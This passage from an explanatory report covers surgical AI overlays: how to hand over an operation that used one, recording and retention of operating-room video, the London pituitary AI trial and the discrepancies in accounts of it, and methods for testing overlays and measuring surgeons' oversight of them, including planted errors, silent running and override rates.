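A **relieving surgeon**, who takes over partway through an operation, needs the most detail. The outgoing surgeon should report which structures she has identified and how, because "the duct, seen directly and confirmed with dye" is a much better basis for clipping than "the duct, where the green overlay is". The relieving surgeon also needs to know whether the overlay is on, when someone last checked it, and what the team did while it may have been wrong. It would be sensible to hide the overlay for a minute so that she can identify the anatomy herself first.

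The **recovery team** needs to know the consequences for the patient but doesn't need the software's version number. After the fictional liver operation, the surgeon would tell them about the burn on the liver, how long the operation took, and which signs of bleeding or leaking bile should make them call her. If the overlay failed without affecting the patient, one sentence in the note is enough.

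A **later reviewer** may be an investigator or a surgeon who is reoperating on the patient. Both need to know which structures the first surgeon confirmed without the overlay. The investigator also needs to know where the log and videos are and when the hospital will delete them.

There is no agreed list for handovers of this kind. Even for ordinary transfers to recovery, *Transfer of Care to PACU* (Stewart, 2026) found that experts had not agreed on the essential items, although checklists had helped in small studies. A hospital that covers overlays in its checklist should add only one or two questions, such as "Did the overlay fail or mislead anyone?" and "Does that change the patient's care?"

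### What operating-room recorders show about the objections

The closest precedent is the operating-room "black box", which records video, sound and the patient's vital signs for teams to review afterwards. *The OR black box in urology* cites first-year data with a median of 20 errors per operation, and reports that nearly all teams supported structured discussions of the recordings. Slosse, Allemang-Trivalle and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of audiovisual recording in the operating room*, cite a study by Jung and colleagues in which technical errors and communication failures fell significantly after a year of use. Because that study compared results over time, it cannot show how much of the fall was due to the recorder.

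Slosse and colleagues surveyed 699 operating-room staff and 132 patients in France. About 85% of the patients favoured the recorders, but 54% of surgical staff and 63% of anaesthesia staff were mistrustful of working with one. More than 80% of staff feared surveillance or control by their superiors, and about 77% feared that the recordings would be used against them. Most staff had never worked with a recorder, so their answers mainly describe expectations. Only 22% of the surgical staff and 36% of the anaesthesia staff who opened the questionnaire completed it, so people with strong opinions may be overrepresented.

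**Surveillance** is a weaker objection to the three-layer record than to a black box, because the record needs no microphones or wall cameras. It still needs some protection against unintended filming, because a keyhole camera films the room whenever someone takes it out of the patient, and a headset's camera films colleagues throughout the operation. Software can blank out the keyhole camera's footage of the room, but removing colleagues from the headset's footage is harder.

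Staff also need to know who will look at the record and why. At Stanford, a working group reviews the black-box reports and presents its findings as problems with the system, not with individuals, according to Stanford Medicine (2022). Administrators interviewed for *Implementation of the Operating Room Black Box Research Program*, about a hospital in Ottawa, also insisted that nobody use the recordings punitively. A hospital could promise the same for overlay logs, and in particular that managers will not rank surgeons by how often they override the marks, but it cannot promise to keep the logs out of court. *Ethics in the operating room*, a review, found that some authors expected recording to improve a team's behaviour, while others feared that being watched would add stress and make surgeons perform worse.

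Privacy is difficult to guarantee. Stanford's system blurs faces and distorts voices, but MIT Technology Review's *What using artificial intelligence to help monitor surgery can teach us* reports that administrators can still see the room, the time and the patient's record number until the recording is deleted, which is enough to work out who was operating. It is more honest to treat the record as identifiable and restrict access to it. Banning official recording would not guarantee privacy either. In *Current perspectives on video and audio recording inside the surgical operating room*, 42% of 679 surgeons and trainees reported the use of mobile phones to record events during operations.

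**Consent** should depend on what the hospital does with the video. Under the Royal College's guide, surgeons should get the patient's agreement to recordings made for purposes other than her own records, such as teaching or research. A hospital that wants to keep the two videos in her records and also send them to the maker to train the next version of the overlay should therefore ask her about the training separately, and a refusal should not affect her treatment. In the French survey, 86% of patients and about 96% of staff wanted formal consent, and most also wanted rules on who owns the recordings.

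Litigation is the objection surgeons have most reason to raise. Cahill and colleagues warn of a "liability trap", in which people who know the outcome watch the video calmly and blame the surgeon for missing something she could not realistically have noticed at the time. AI could make this worse. An investigator might run a 2029 version of the software on a 2026 recording and find a nerve, but that would not show that a careful surgeon would have seen it during the operation.

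To reduce this hindsight bias, reviewers could first watch the displayed video up to the moment of the decision, without knowing what happened to the patient, and write down what they would have done. They could then look at the raw video and any later analysis. The record can also protect a surgeon. In the worked example, it proves that she found the error and corrected it before cutting deeply. Slosse and colleagues note that some insurers have begun to use recorders because they expect fewer lawsuits, but this isn't evidence that recorders have that effect.

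Recording should start automatically whenever the overlay does, because surgeons who fear lawsuits may otherwise not record their most difficult operations. *Computer vision in surgery* describes a survey in which surgeons recorded fewer than 40% of their operations, although they would have liked to record up to 80%. Their reasons included legal worries, missing equipment and hospital policies.

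**The extra work** is mostly in writing the note, since the log and videos need no typing. Four or five sentences might take a surgeon two minutes, which matters at the end of a long operating list. But software that drafts the routine parts of the note could save more time than these sentences add.

### How long to keep it

Stanford deletes its black-box recordings after 30 days. That reassures staff and leaves time to discuss teamwork, but it is far too short for an injury claim. Even the AI Act's six-month minimum for logs may be too short. In England, for example, a patient generally has three years to sue from the time she learns of the injury.

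Storing video may cost less than hospitals expect. At 8 megabits per second, an hour of video takes 3.6 gigabytes, so two videos of a three-hour operation take 21.6 gigabytes. If a terabyte costs $20 a month, storing both would cost about $5 a year. A hospital that does 1,000 such operations a year and keeps the videos for five years would eventually store 108 terabytes, for about $26,000 a year. Backups, security and staff to handle requests would add to this, and might cost more than the storage itself. An event log with one short line per second would take only a few megabytes per operation, so hospitals would have little reason to delete it early.

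Keeping only clips of the key steps would cut the cost, but *The Next Upgrade for Surgical Procedure-Based Assessments*, a British paper on using video to assess trainees, warns that a court could treat this as destroying evidence. It recommends keeping the original unedited and making any clips from a copy. Deleting whole recordings on a preset date is easier to defend, as long as the hospital stops the deletion once it learns of an injury or a complaint.

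A hospital could also keep recordings for longer if the log shows a fault or an unplanned switch-off. But if it kept only those, the archive would consist almost entirely of operations that went wrong. It should also keep a random sample of uneventful operations, to show how often the marks are wrong in ordinary use.

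## How should these systems be tested before and after adoption?

Hospitals can use recordings of ordinary operations to keep checking an overlay they already use. Developers have to decide earlier, and with less evidence, when a system that does well on still images or in a simulator is ready for patients. The London pituitary system is the best-documented example of that step, although news accounts of its first operation are misleading about what the surgeons were testing.

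### The London operation and its trial

In May 2026, surgeons at the National Hospital for Neurology and Neurosurgery removed an 11 mm pituitary tumour from Rhys Hibbert, 48, whose sight was at risk, while AI analysed the live video. University College London Hospitals (UCLH), which runs the hospital, announced the operation on 27 August. *World-first* (Iraola Iribarren, 2026) called it brain surgery "guided live by artificial intelligence". According to University College London's announcement, which Human Progress reprinted at length, the software helped the team "make more precise decisions" by highlighting critical structures. Sophia Bano, one of the developers, described the software in The National as "supporting the surgeon".

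The operation was part of a clinical trial, but The Next Web's *London surgeons remove brain tumour in first AI-assisted operation of its kind* noted that nobody had disclosed the trial's name, size or design. The likely registry entry, NCT07568366, at first seems to describe a different project, because the summary in Syfrah's copy (2026) says the software's output appears on tablets for residents and nurses "rather than the lead surgeon".

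It is the same study. Khan and colleagues, who published the results on 3 October, give that registration number. A Pituitary Foundation article co-written by Hani Marcus, the operating surgeon, discusses Hibbert's operation and the study together. The study's first patient was also a 48-year-old man with a tumour of at least 10 mm. The accounts still differ on the display and its purpose.

| Account | Where the marks appeared | Purpose |
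|---|---|---|
| Registry summary | Tablets for residents and nurses | Education and team coordination |
| Registry entry for the intervention | A "supplementary monitor" | Not stated |
| University announcement, August | Not stated | More precise decisions by the surgical team |
| Khan and colleagues, October | A second monitor, off until the team pressed a pedal | Training and education, with decision support to follow |

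The published study is the best guide because it describes what the team did, not what it planned, though it does not explain what happened to the tablets. The lead surgeon could see the marks when surgeons normally consult other navigation tools, so the marks may have affected where he cut, even though the display was called educational. A display's purpose also determines what its developers need to test. A teaching display has to be right often enough not to mislead a trainee, while a display for the operating surgeon also has to be safe when it is wrong just before a cut.

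News accounts describe software that identified nerves and blood vessels, but in the study's first case it marked only the sella, and imperfectly. The surgeons removed the whole tumour without complications, but they worked from the ordinary picture. brainstrust, a brain tumour charity, rightly cautions that one case cannot show that the AI caused the improvement in the patient's sight.

*UK hospital touts ‘first use’ of AI to support neurosurgeon* (Paone, 2026) quotes UCLH's claim to the first use of AI to support a neurosurgeon in real time during live surgery, but Khan and colleagues cite an earlier system that drew boxes around structures during pituitary surgery. They claim only the first series in live neurosurgery to combine pixel-level marking with results on patients and users. Bano told reporters that the system was trained on "hundreds of surgical videos", but the marking software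 in the study was trained on 2,157 frames from 110 patients. She may have been counting videos used for other parts of the project, such as recognising instruments.

The registry entry, which Patient.info also carries, gives an estimated start of 1 June, after Hibbert's operation. It lists feasibility as the only primary outcome and safety as a secondary one, while the published study treats both as primary. The planned number of patients is also inconsistent. A June preprint, *Computer Vision for Real-Time Anatomical Navigation in Neurosurgery*, reports six patients and says the system worked in four. The October paper covers eight patients and gives the planned number as six in one place and eight in another. The team may have added two patients to make up for the two in whom the system didn't work. That would do little harm in a feasibility study, but adding patients after seeing early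 results can bias the findings of a safety trial.

### What IDEAL and DECIDE-AI ask about users

The London team followed IDEAL, a framework for testing new operations and surgical devices in stages. The stages are Idea, Development, Exploration, Assessment and Long-term study, with a preclinical Stage 0 before them.

| Stage | Usual study | What to find out about users | London system |
|---|---|---|---|
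| 0 | Laboratory and simulator | Can surgeons use it as intended? | Tests on still images and a simulator |
| 1, Idea | The first few patients | Does it work in a real operating theatre, and how does the team react? | Six uses in 2026 |
| 2a, Development | Tens of patients, with changes still allowed | What do users need changed, and can other teams use it? | 20 to 30 cases planned |
| 2b, Exploration | Several hospitals, with a more stable design | How long do surgeons take to learn it, and which patients does it suit? | Proposed |
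| 3, Assessment | A comparative trial, usually randomised | Do surgeons do better with it than without it? | Not yet |
| 4, Long-term study | Registries and surveillance | Do new problems appear in wider use? | Not yet |

IDEAL covers any surgical innovation. DECIDE-AI, a reporting guideline published in 2022, covers early clinical studies of AI that supports decisions, and it focuses more on the people using the system. Researchers following it should report who the users were, how they were trained, and whether they used the system as intended. They should also report errors, software changes, usability, learning curves, and occasions when users disagreed with the system or changed their minds because of it.

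A study can meet every item of a reporting guideline and still leave the main safety question open. Khan and colleagues report much of what DECIDE-AI asks for. The team practised on a simulator and was briefed on the software's limits. Three surgeons and one scrub nurse used the system, and the researchers logged each change to it. They say much less about disagreement, describing only in a phrase how well the marks fitted the anatomy in each operation. They also acknowledge paying less attention to cases in which the software may have changed a surgeon's decision for the better.

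Marcus's agreement with the system's marks would be hard to interpret. Two residents on his research team outlined the training images and he spot-checked them, so when he later agreed with a mark during an operation, he was partly agreeing with his own team's earlier judgement. It would be better to test the system with surgeons from another hospital.

### What six or thirty operations can prove

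No patient in the London series had an injury to a blood vessel or nerve. If the true injury rate is p, the chance of seeing no injuries in n operations is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For six operations, the limit is 39%. For 30, the maximum planned for the next stage, it is 9.5%. The next stage could therefore finish without an injury even if the system injured almost one patient in ten. Nobody expects a rate that high, because of what surgeons already know about pituitary surgery, but 30 operations would add little to that knowledge. If the true rate were 1%, the team would have a 74% chance of seeing no injuries in 30 operations.

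Proving that an overlay prevents a rare injury takes far more patients. Suppose a trial aims to show that an overlay halves major bile duct injuries from 0.3% to 0.15%. With 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the fall if it is real) and the usual two-sided 5% threshold for significance, the number of patients in each group is approximately:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

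Here p₁ is 0.003 and p₂ is 0.0015, which gives about 15,600 patients per group, or more than 31,000 in total. The researchers would expect about 47 injuries without the overlay and 23 with it. A single hospital doing 1,000 gallbladder operations a year would need about 31 years to recruit that many patients.

Even that number is correct only if the outcome of each operation is independent of the others. If using an overlay changes how surgeons work without it, researchers may prefer to assign each surgeon to one method for the whole trial. But patients of the same surgeon tend to have similar outcomes, so each extra patient adds less information. With 50 patients per surgeon and a correlation of 0.01 between their outcomes, the trial needs 1 + 49 × 0.01 = 1.49 times as many patients, or about 23,000 per group.

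A trial is feasible if it measures an outcome more common than injury, such as how often surgeons achieve the critical view of safety. About 150 patients per group would be enough to detect a rise in that rate from 60% to 75%, although the rate is only a stand-in for injuries.

Small studies can also miss real differences, and researchers then sometimes conclude that two methods are equally good. *Reconstructed Three-Dimensional vs. Two-Dimensional Visualization in Unilateral Biportal Endoscopic Spine Surgery*, a simulation study, had 80% power only for very large differences, of about 1.43 standard deviations. It attributes its non-significant results to low power instead of claiming that the two views are equivalent. No distraction was recorded in six London operations, but so few cases could also have missed a real effect.

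### Tests with little risk to patients

Testers can find many of the dangerous failures without thousands of patients. No source sets out a complete sequence of tests for overlays, but the London work and the failures described in earlier sections suggest one. Testers would first try the software on stored recordings and in a simulator, then run it during real operations with its output hidden.

**Accuracy on recordings** should be tested first, with separate results for each structure and each kind of patient. An average over all structures would have hidden how poorly the London software identified the carotid arteries. The software missed most of the artery, and only 54.3% of the pixels it labeled as artery were correct.

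Khan and colleagues set no formal pass mark, although they considered a Dice score of about 70% for the sella a reasonable minimum. They later added the carotid arteries to the display. A developer should set a pass mark for each structure before seeing the results, and keep the structure off the screen until the software meets that mark. The pass mark should reflect how surgeons will use the overlay. For an artery, the share of the vessel that the software finds may matter more than the Dice score.

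The test set also has to include enough difficult patients. The London team held back 13 of its 110 patients for testing. If only two of the 13 had scars from earlier surgery, the result for scarred patients would depend on those two people. During the trial, the marks were only partly correct in a patient who had already had two pituitary operations.

After that test, the team retrained the software on all 110 patients and then on each new trial patient. This makes good use of scarce recordings, but the published accuracy figures no longer apply to the software in use. Each new operation can still be a fair test of the version used in it if someone scores the recording before adding it to the training data.

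**Simulation with planted errors** tests the surgeon and the software together. *Real-time Computer Vision Assisted Navigation for Endoscopic Pituitary Surgery* describes a good starting point. Surgeons first commented aloud as they used the system, then took part in a randomised comparison. The paper leaves over-reliance for later research and does not report planting any errors.

The same simulator could reproduce the error from the first London patient by extending the sella outline over a carotid artery. In other runs, the software could leave out the artery, freeze the mark or shift it by 4 mm. The researchers would record whether the surgeon rejected the mark before opening the bone there. They would also need runs with correct marks, because a surgeon who ignores every mark avoids all the planted errors, and runs with no marks, because some surgeons would make the same mistake without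 any overlay.

Surgeons in a test should know that the overlay can be wrong, but not which marks are wrong. If half the marks are wrong, surgeons will quickly learn to distrust the overlay, and the test will overestimate how often they catch errors in practice. If only one in 200 is wrong, the test will take too long. Researchers could place a few errors among many correct marks and repeat the test on different days. If 20 surgeons each saw five wrong marks and together rejected 80 of the 100, a simple 95% confidence interval for the rejection rate would run from about 71% to 87%. The real uncertainty would be wider because decisions by the same surgeon tend to be similar.

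Some runs should also include an unexpected event unrelated to the marks, such as a swab left at the edge of the picture or bleeding away from the target. The London researchers counted distractions and disruptions on video of the operating theatre and found none. But a surgeon who misses a swab because she is concentrating on an outline can look attentive on that video, so this count would not detect inattentional blindness.

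Simulation can also test whether extra information helps surgeons reject errors. *Calibrating trust in AI-assisted pituitary surgery* describes an online experiment that randomised 70 clinicians to a basic or an enhanced version of a pituitary AI system to study trust and performance. Planting errors in the AI's output would make such a comparison more informative, because trust is desirable only when the system's mark is right.

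The London system's confidence score is a good candidate for such a test. It averages the software's predicted probabilities over the pixels classified as a structure, so missed pixels don't affect it. Suppose a carotid artery fills 1,000 pixels. With the accuracy measured before the trial, the software would mark about 250 pixels, of which 136 were artery. If it gave those 250 an average probability of 90%, the screen would show "Carotid: 90%" even though most of the artery was unmarked. Khan and colleagues say the score indicates confidence and does not directly measure accuracy. Researchers still need to find out whether surgeons interpret it that way.

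**Silent running** means running the software during live operations with its output hidden from everyone in the theatre. Reviewers later compare its marks with the recording. This tests the system with real blood, smoke, cameras and cables, without letting a wrong mark influence the surgeon. The connection still has to avoid affecting the surgeon's video. The London team took its feed from the main monitor, so the surgical video did not pass through the new computer.

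The London team does not report a silent stage. A silent stage might have revealed the error over the carotid artery before a surgeon could see it. It might also have revealed the fault that stopped the computer from starting in two operations on the same day, although a check before each operation caught that fault in time. The number of silent operations needed depends on how rare a fault the team wants to find. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault at least once, the team needs 29 operations if the fault affects 10% of operations and 14 if it affects 20%.

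The software should run for a whole day's operating list, not just for the few minutes in which the surgeon would use it. In tests before the London operations, the delay was 50 to 100 milliseconds. The surgeons noticed a delay in only one operation, when it was about 100 milliseconds and the computer had been running continuously across two cases. Silent running would reveal slowdowns like this, but not how surgeons respond to the marks.

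### Supervised use and a comparative trial

Once the software has passed these tests, a few trained surgeons can use it under close supervision. The team should review every operation before starting the next, as the London researchers did between operating sessions. They used four versions of the software in six operations, and no version in more than two. Changing the software this often is reasonable when the aim is to find and fix faults, but pooling the results cannot show how accurate or safe the final version is.

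The team should also decide beforehand what would make it stop. For a pituitary overlay, one rule could be that if the sella outline ever covers a carotid artery, the team hides the outline for all later patients until the developers have corrected the fault and tested the new version on recordings. Without such a rule, the people who built the system have to judge an error's seriousness just after it happens, when they have the most reason to continue.

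A comparative trial needs a fixed version of the software. If an urgent fix is necessary, the researchers should separately analyse patients treated before and after it. The surgeons should include people who did not help to develop the system, because researchers could otherwise mistake the developers' enthusiasm for a benefit of the overlay. All the surgeons should have passed the steepest part of the learning curve before the comparison begins, so that unfamiliarity with the overlay is not mistaken for a fault in it.

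Scorers should watch the plain video of each operation without knowing whether the surgeon had an overlay. They should count the steps at which the surgeon came close to harming a critical structure, since these are more common than injuries. The trial should also report operating time and any action the surgeon took because of an overlay mark. The special controls for the colonoscopy software require clinical testing, but laws and regulators do not require such a trial for every overlay. A hospital may therefore have to ask for one before buying.

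### After an update

Overlays change after hospitals buy them, and an update that improves average performance can make the system worse for some patients. Suppose the old version of a program finds a nerve in 180 of 200 test recordings and the new version finds it in 186. The new version could have found the nerve in ten recordings where the old one missed it, but missed it in four where the old one found it. Someone should review those four recordings before the hospital installs the update, because they may all come from patients with the same unusual anatomy.

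For that comparison, the hospital or an independent body needs a set of recordings that the developer has never used for training. It should test every new version on them, then run it silently for a few weeks on the hospital's own equipment. The check has to cover the whole device, not only the AI, because a new camera or a different make of monitor can matter as much as a new AI model. The London system failed to start because of a setting in the computer's boot process, and a change in software design caused the TruDi curette recall.

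Ordinary monitoring is too slow to replace these checks. Suppose an update raises the share of operations in which a landmark check fails from 2% to 4%. By the same formula as before, a hospital would need about 1,140 operations before the update and 1,140 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. At 200 operations a year, it would need almost six years after the update to collect enough data. Hospitals would find such problems sooner if they pooled their results by software version.

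Surgeons also need to know about updates, because an uncoloured patch on the overlay may no longer mean what it did before. A short session in which they review recordings, including some that the new version gets wrong, would show whether they understand the change.

### Measuring oversight itself

A hospital that relies on surgeons to catch the software's errors should measure how well they catch them. The following four measures would show this, whereas questionnaires about trust and usability cannot.

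| Measure | How to collect it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong marks rejected | Plant errors in a simulator and count those that the surgeon rejects before acting | A surgeon who ignores the overlay gets a perfect score, so count the correct marks she uses as well |
| Time to switch off | Time the interval from the first visible sign of a fault to a plain picture | The result looks too good if timing starts only when someone speaks |
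| Unaided performance | Repeat a test without the overlay and compare it with the surgeon's earlier result | Practice on the simulator can hide a loss of skill |
| Completeness of records | Ask an outsider to work out what the overlay showed at each irreversible step, and why the surgeon acted | Ready-made sentences in a template can make a poor record look complete |

The time a surgeon takes to switch off the overlay is more useful if it is split into the time to notice a fault and the time to act on it. If she takes 40 seconds to notice that a mark has frozen and two seconds to press the pedal, a better pedal can save two seconds at most. She needs a clearer warning, or a habit of checking the mark against something that moves.

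An outsider can easily check the records for a random sample of operations. For example, they could examine 20 operations with three irreversible steps each, using the surgeon's notes, event logs and videos. If they can explain 45 of the 60 steps, the records are 75% complete. The other 15 steps would show what the hospital needs to fix, such as an unrecorded software version or a note that doesn't mention the overlay.

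The **override rate** is the share of marks that surgeons reject. A low rate could mean either that the software is accurate or that surgeons follow it without checking. Managers may still find this measure more tempting because the system can sometimes count it automatically.

Two surgeons can have the same override rate but catch different shares of the software's errors. Suppose each sees 1,000 marks and overrides 20, a rate of 2%. The software is wrong 20 times for surgeon A, and she catches every error. It is wrong 100 times for surgeon B, whose patients have more difficult anatomy, and she catches 20 of the errors but follows the other 80. A surgeon who never looks at the second monitor could have a rate of zero, although she is not following the software at all.

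Changes in the rate are just as hard to interpret. If it falls from 5% to 2% after six months, the software may have improved or the surgeons may have stopped checking. Setting a target for the rate would make matters worse, because surgeons could meet it by accepting marks they doubt.

To tell these cases apart, the hospital has to examine the marks surgeons accepted as well as those they rejected. Independent reviewers could take 200 accepted marks at random, outline the anatomy on the raw video without seeing the overlay, and compare their outlines with the marks. They would find no wrong marks among surgeon A's and about 16 among surgeon B's.
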